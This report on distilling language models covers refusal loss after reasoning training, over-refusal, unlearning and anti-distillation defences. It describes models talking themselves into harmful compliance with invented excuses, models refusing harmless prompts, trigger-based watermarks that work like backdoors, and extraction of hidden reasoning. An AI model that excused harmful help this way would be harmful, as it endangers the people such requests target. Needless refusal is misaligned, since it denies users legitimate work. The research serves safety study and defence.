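Training a model to reason can greatly weaken its refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models before and after training on maths, programming or other reasoning tasks. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the StrongReject requests before this training, and to between 60 and 95 per cent after it. One of them, s1.1-7B, was trained on only 1,000 examples.

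In 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful cases, the model's reasoning had justified helping, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal card details was probably a security professional. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for common phrases used in such excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so a curator would have had no such excuses to remove. The same behaviour appeared in models trained only with reinforcement learning, so it isn't specific to learning from a teacher's text.

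The models could still identify harmful requests, labelling 95 to 99 per cent of them as unsafe when asked to classify them. Yong and Bach also examined s1.1's activations as it reasoned. Sentences that made excuses strengthened a pattern associated with compliance and weakened one associated with perceived harm. When the researchers regenerated those sentences without the excuses, neither pattern changed much. When they strengthened the perceived-harm pattern after an excuse, the model began refusing again.

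*DataShield* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models recognise harmful prompts but comply with them more often. It estimates how strongly each training example pushes the model towards compliance, so a developer can remove the worst ones before training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns recognition into refusal. That would explain why refusals are easy to lose and fairly easy to restore.

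Even the formatting of the training data matters. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three small chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from the dataset's replies and half from a larger teacher's soft labels. They trained each student once with the special markers that separate chat turns and once without, but used the markers in every test. The table shows each student's largest increase in harmful replies, in per cent.

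| Student and test | Before training | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The teacher doesn't seem to be the main cause. Training Gemma on the dataset's replies alone, with markers, raised its rate to 53.2 per cent. Leaving out the markers preserved refusals but lost most of the benefit of training. Gemma's score for matching reference replies rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with markers, but only to 23.6 without them.

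Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that the damage depends more on the combination of the student's and teacher's formats than on the student's format alone, which they consider the main cause. The large increases in harmful replies came when both models used the same format. When only the student or only the teacher was given the markers, the rates of harmful replies from Llama and Gemma stayed within 2.3 points of where they started.

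### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add prompts that call for refusal to the dataset. To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful requests and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They gave R1 each request with the relevant safety policy, as in deliberative alignment, and had it reason and reply. GPT-4o then scored the outputs for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. Of these, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team chose 1,000 that covered a range of topics and sources. Across five models distilled from R1, training on these examples raised the average safety score by 40 points and lowered the average reasoning score by 1.1.

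Even fewer safety examples can be enough if they are included from the start of training. Yong and Bach added 50 random STAR-1 examples to the 1,000 used for s1.1-7B and trained the original model again on the combined set. The resulting model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, with no loss on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond. About 37 per cent of its safe replies still contained an excuse for helping with the harmful request, but the model no longer acted on it.

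Jiang and colleagues had less success with 40,000 examples. R1's 70B student wrote five replies to each prompt, and they kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard rated all five safe. This filter kept 8,591 of the 12,500 plainly worded harmful requests and probably removed many that a student most needed to practise on. Training on the filtered data raised the 7B student's StrongReject score from 36.4 to 53.4 per cent and barely changed its LiveCodeBench programming score.

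When GPT-3.5 wrote the replies to the same prompts, the student's safety score reached 95.2 per cent, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3 to 14.5. GPT-3.5 doesn't write long reasoning traces, so its replies may have taught the student to skip reasoning. That would help explain both results, since students that skipped their reasoning had also refused more.

Mixing reasoning data into safety training can help preserve reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and its student models on about 50,000 examples that combined safety instructions with reasoning traces. Refusals on the Chinese benchmark rose by 18.4 points, with no significant loss in reasoning.

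Training on a safe teacher's replies to harmful requests can also make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages, then trained three chat models on the replies without first removing unsafe ones. On a separate multilingual test, Gemma-2-2B's rate of harmful replies rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. Llama-3-8B's change was too small to distinguish from chance. All three models also lost between 4 and 8 points on GSM8K.

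A judge classed 57.2 per cent of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33.1 per cent as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject. Training only on the simple refusals reduced the harmful rate to 4.0 per cent for Qwen and 5.9 per cent for Llama, both below their starting rates, but Gemma's rate was still 12.0 per cent. The researchers blame the boundary cases for the harmful replies, but training only on simple refusals also excluded the remaining tenth of o1-mini's replies, some of which may have been harmful. The models' maths scores did not recover with this training.

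*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own safety examples, which should keep them closer to its usual way of reasoning. But a model that rarely refuses produces few refusals to train on, so the method adds an instruction telling the student to reason about safety, then filters the results with Llama-Guard.

A model that is safe on release may not stay safe after someone else fine-tunes it. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), students that learned from fixed safety data complied with 0.31 per cent of harmful requests at first, but 15.47 per cent after further fine-tuning. For students of a teacher whose safety training came after pretraining, the rate rose from 1.78 to 15.82 per cent. Safety lasted better when the teacher had learned it during pretraining and passed it on through on-policy distillation, but this advantage shrank when teacher and student came from different model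 families.

### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on StrongReject, so a developer also needs to test the model on harmless requests. In DeepSeek's tests of its rivals, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both gave unsafe replies about 10 per cent of the time. But o1 refused about half of all requests, while Claude refused fewer than any other model tested.

A student can be both unsafe and overcautious. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) tested R1's students on XSTest, which includes both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The 1.5B student fully refused 18.0 per cent of the harmless prompts, while the 14B and 32B students fully refused 4.8 per cent. The 32B student fully refused only 26.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, which safety training raised to 81.0 per cent.

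Including harmless prompts in the safety data is one way to keep the student from learning to refuse harmless requests. More than half of SafeChain's 40,000 prompts are harmless, while STAR-1's 1,000 are all harmful. The training method can also help. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but it applied on-policy distillation in a targeted way, and its students didn't learn to refuse such instructions.

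### Removing knowledge through distillation

Incomplete inheritance is useful when the teacher has an ability the student shouldn't have. Developers can suppress a dangerous ability through unlearning, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is much harder to restore the ability in a new student trained to match the suppressed model.

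They first trained small models, each with one ability to keep and one to remove. One model learned English and Korean, and they tried to remove the Korean. Another learned arithmetic, and they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They also trained comparison models that had never seen the unwanted material. To test whether an ability was gone, they fine-tuned each model on it for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and used the fastest recovery as the result.

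Training a model that knew Korean to match an English-only model's outputs did not fully remove its Korean. It learned to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly, yet it relearned Korean quickly. A student with random initial weights imitated the same English-only model and then relearned Korean about as slowly as that model did, so the model that had known Korean must have kept some trace of it in its weights that didn't show in its outputs.

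The team then replaced the ideal teacher with models suppressed by three standard unlearning methods. Each time, a randomly initialised student resisted relearning better than its teacher. The student's resistance depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80 per cent accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3 per cent on the unwanted ones. The weakest left it with 62 and 6.8 per cent, and its student was less resistant.

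Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N.

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95 per cent of the wanted performance or completes one pass through the pretraining data. A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn but takes more training to repair. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

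The results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used 0.015 per cent as much text as Gemma's original pretraining did.

These students learned from soft labels on existing text, not from a curated file of the teacher's outputs. Sampled text contains less information per token, so it might transfer even less of a suppressed ability. But a randomly initialised student would need an enormous amount of it to learn language, so developers who use sampled text usually start with a pretrained student. If that student learned the dangerous material in its own pretraining, training it on teacher outputs that never mention the material won't remove it.

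## What the owner of a teacher can withhold or forbid

A developer who doesn't own the teacher can train only on what its owner releases. The table lists the usual levels of access, from most to least.

| What the owner provides | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Compute probabilities for any text, score the student's own replies, and run the teacher without limits or monitoring |
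| Next-token probabilities | Train on soft labels, or use on-policy distillation if the interface will score text the student wrote |
| Full reasoning traces | Fine-tune the student on the working as well as the answer |
| Summaries of the traces | Fine-tune on the answer and an outline of the working |
| Final answers only | Fine-tune on answers, or have the teacher write questions and judge other models' outputs |

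According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, companies that distil with permission may use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, while those without permission often have only covert or indirect access.

If the owner withholds the probabilities, a developer can still estimate them from repeated samples. But even with 1,000 replies to one prompt, an estimate of 8 per cent is uncertain by about 2 percentage points, so collecting probabilities this way is very expensive.

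A student model can also learn from a teacher's final answers without imitating them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of having Claude grade replies against a marking scheme. Such grades can serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, so they can help train the student without any of Claude's reasoning.

### How much a student loses when the reasoning is hidden

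OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the full traces of their reasoning models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. O'Shei doesn't give the size of the gap, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

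In the web-agent experiments described earlier, the student did best with the teacher's reasoning, worse without it, and worst when the visible reasoning was apparently closer to a summary. A summary may therefore be worse than no reasoning at all, but the teacher also had a larger thinking budget in that case, which may explain some of the difference.

A developer can ask the teacher to reconstruct its hidden reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished reply and write it out. The results would resemble the traces written with the answer already known, so they may be poor training data for a student that already reasons well.

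OpenAI has also made its hidden traces harder to extract. In its tests, attempts to recover protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its interface now discards later reasoning if anyone edits an earlier message, which could also affect developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the first sign that an agent has gone wrong is often in its trace.

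### Terms, licences and paid services

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms forbidding customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Whether these terms cover a given model depends on what counts as competing. A general chatbot probably would count, but a maths tutor for school laptops might not, so the tutor's developer should check the current wording before generating any data.

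Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which isn't the same as theft. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, points out that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude "illicitly", not "illegally". A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a provider may have little legal recourse against someone who downloads a dataset that a customer published.

Open-weight licences differ on whether a model's outputs may be used to train other models. In the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林 (2026) notes that DeepSeek expressly allows others to distil R1, while R1's own students are also subject to the licences of their Qwen or Llama base models. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the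 start of its name.

Some providers sell distillation as a service. In 2024, OpenAI began letting customers store a large model's outputs and fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model on them, and Amazon introduced a similar service for models on its Bedrock platform. The customer gets a cheaper model with the provider's permission, but the provider hosts that model and keeps its weights.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

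OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out in January 2025. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

Anthropic gave more detail in its statement that month. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

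The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

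Two days later, Anthropic published new counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning traces to fine-tune its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its customers' requests to Claude and trained on some of the exchanges |
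| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed on selected customers' requests and collected reasoning traces |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected and cleaned traces, and had Claude judge outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to make training data |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's count works out at about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's at about 250,000. An exchange isn't necessarily a training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected.

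China's government rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use, and it threatened countermeasures against any US restrictions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

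Four of the six companies didn't immediately respond to Chan's questions. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to a request outside office hours. DeepSeek had earlier acknowledged that V3's pretraining data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't added such answers on purpose.

### What is alleged and what is shown

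Providers can count the requests that reach their servers, but identifying who sent them is harder. Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other firms. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

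Some evidence comes from outside the companies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers from seven institutions showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from closed models. Their findings suggested that Moonshot may have used such reasoning, and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The findings don't show how much either company gained from it.

Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had been public since January. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence.

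The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report gives little support for this. Its account of Moonshot's traffic mentions Opus models but not Fable. The report says only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it doesn't identify that case as Moonshot's.

White House adviser Michael Kratsios had made a similar accusation about K3 in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, too soon to train a new frontier model. The timing is a good argument against Fable having shaped K3's pretraining, but fine-tuning can be much quicker. Guha and colleagues used 25,000 processor hours to fine-tune a 7B student on 1.2 million answers, which would take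 about two days on 512 processors, though K3 is far larger.

Several AI researchers said on X that the K3 accusations were political or reckless. They pointed to the lack of evidence and argued that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted, and some credited K3's own technical innovations. There are good reasons to doubt that sampled text alone explains such a model. Someone still has to pretrain it, and the scores of R1's students depended heavily on their base models. Kratsios himself acknowledged in an April memo that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

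But the amounts of text are large enough to matter. If Alibaba kept only 1 per cent of its 151 million exchanges, it would have 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for all its R1 students. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The public evidence therefore makes it plausible that teacher text contributed to some of these models' reasoning and coding skills, but it doesn't establish the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work. Only the accused companies could test the effect directly on their own models, by training the same base model with and without the teacher's text.

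### Altering answers for suspected distillers

US security agencies recommend that US AI companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, points out that the companies would do this without telling the user.

If a provider gave worse answers to accounts it suspected of distilling, honest customers who looked suspicious would get them too and not know why. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 accounts are distilling. A detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts would flag 95 distillers and 99 honest customers. A company that generates evaluation data or tests its software at scale could easily look like a distiller.

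### Rewriting traces

A safer approach for honest users would be to give everyone traces that read well but teach badly. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, tested this in three steps:

1. The teacher answers a question and writes its reasoning as usual.
2. A second model rewrites the reasoning, under an instruction to make it less useful for training while keeping the correct answer and the meaning.
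3. The customer receives only the rewritten version.

To find the best instruction, they had another model propose candidates. They trained small stand-in students on traces rewritten under each candidate p, and scored it by how much accuracy those students lost:

f(p) = average of [Acc(student trained on original traces) − Acc(student trained on traces rewritten under p)].

The model that proposes instructions receives the scores of earlier instructions and generates new ones. With the best instruction, students scored below 20 per cent on both GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy fell by up to about 61 per cent, with larger reductions for more capable students.

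The 7B teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on GSM8K and 22 per cent on MATH, because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of its mistakes. A company protecting its best model shouldn't expect this benefit, because it has no far stronger model to do the rewriting. Its customers would also have to wait and pay for a second model to process every trace, and would no longer see how the teacher reached its answer.

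Checking the final answers wouldn't help the student's developer, because the rewritten traces still end correctly. Paraphrasing the traces or giving more weight to the important steps made the students even worse. The developer could still notice the problem by training a small pilot student before buying more data, or could discard the traces and keep only the answers. Ma and colleagues assumed that all the data came from one teacher, so mixing in traces from other teachers might weaken the effect.

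### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the teacher's choice of tokens as it writes. The provider takes a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and makes a second copy, with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. If the worse copy gives a token more probability than the original does, training on that token will tend to push a student in the same harmful direction. For each possible token v, the provider computes

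Δ(v) = [log p_worse(v) − log p_original(v)] / ε,

where ε is the size of the shift. The teacher then samples from

p(v) ∝ p_T(v)^(1/τ) · exp(λ · Δ(v)),

where τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "divide" a probability of 60 per cent and "multiply" 40, and τ is 1. If λΔ is 0 for "divide" and 1 for "multiply", the chance of "multiply" rises to 64 per cent.

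The method needs two extra passes through a small model for every token. The loss of quality is worse for customers. Ma and colleagues found that settings strong enough to impede students often produced unnatural or incoherent text, while their rewriting method harmed students more and left the teacher more accurate. A curator can also catch incoherent text more easily, with a judge or by reading a sample, and an answer check would remove outputs with wrong answers.

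Ma and colleagues also compared their method with DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer so that its outputs are harder to learn from. The provider can't adjust DOGe's strength without retraining, so it can't apply the defence to suspicious accounts alone.

### Watermarks and other signs of a student's source

A watermark doesn't stop distillation but may help a provider recognise it afterwards. Ma and colleagues' version works like a harmless backdoor:

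1. The provider chooses a secret trigger and a target phrase to go with it.
2. The rewriting model works the pair into 10 per cent of the traces.
3. The provider later prompts a suspected student with the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target.

Testing with five prompts detected the watermark in every trial with a Llama 8B student, in 98 per cent with a Qwen 1.5B student and in 55 per cent with a Llama 3B student. Testing with 20 prompts detected it in at least 99 per cent of trials for all three. False alarm rates on undistilled models ranged from zero to 2 per cent. An older method based on synonyms also detected most students, but it wrongly flagged undistilled models in at least 76 per cent of trials.

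These false-alarm rates come from 100 trials per setting, so even where there were no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. The trials also reused the same few models, so they don't show how other unrelated models would respond. A provider would need to test many unrelated models before basing an accusation on a match.

The watermark is a slight nuisance to honest users, since a tenth of the traces contain a statement unrelated to their question. It survived paraphrasing and a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign, and both reduced the students' accuracy. Ma and colleagues assumed that the student's maker didn't know what the watermark said. A curator who looked for odd phrases that recur across unrelated questions might find the watermark and remove only the passages that contain it.

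A model's style can also help identify its teacher, as a classifier showed in the preference-leakage experiments. But that classifier had to distinguish among only three teachers. Text from popular chatbots is also common on the web, so a model could resemble one because of ordinary pretraining.

Even a reliable watermark would show only that the student had trained on marked text, not how its developer obtained that text. Anthropic says some companies buy transcripts from resellers, which often save exchanges without their users' knowledge. A developer could also get marked text from a public dataset without knowing that the original source had forbidden this use.
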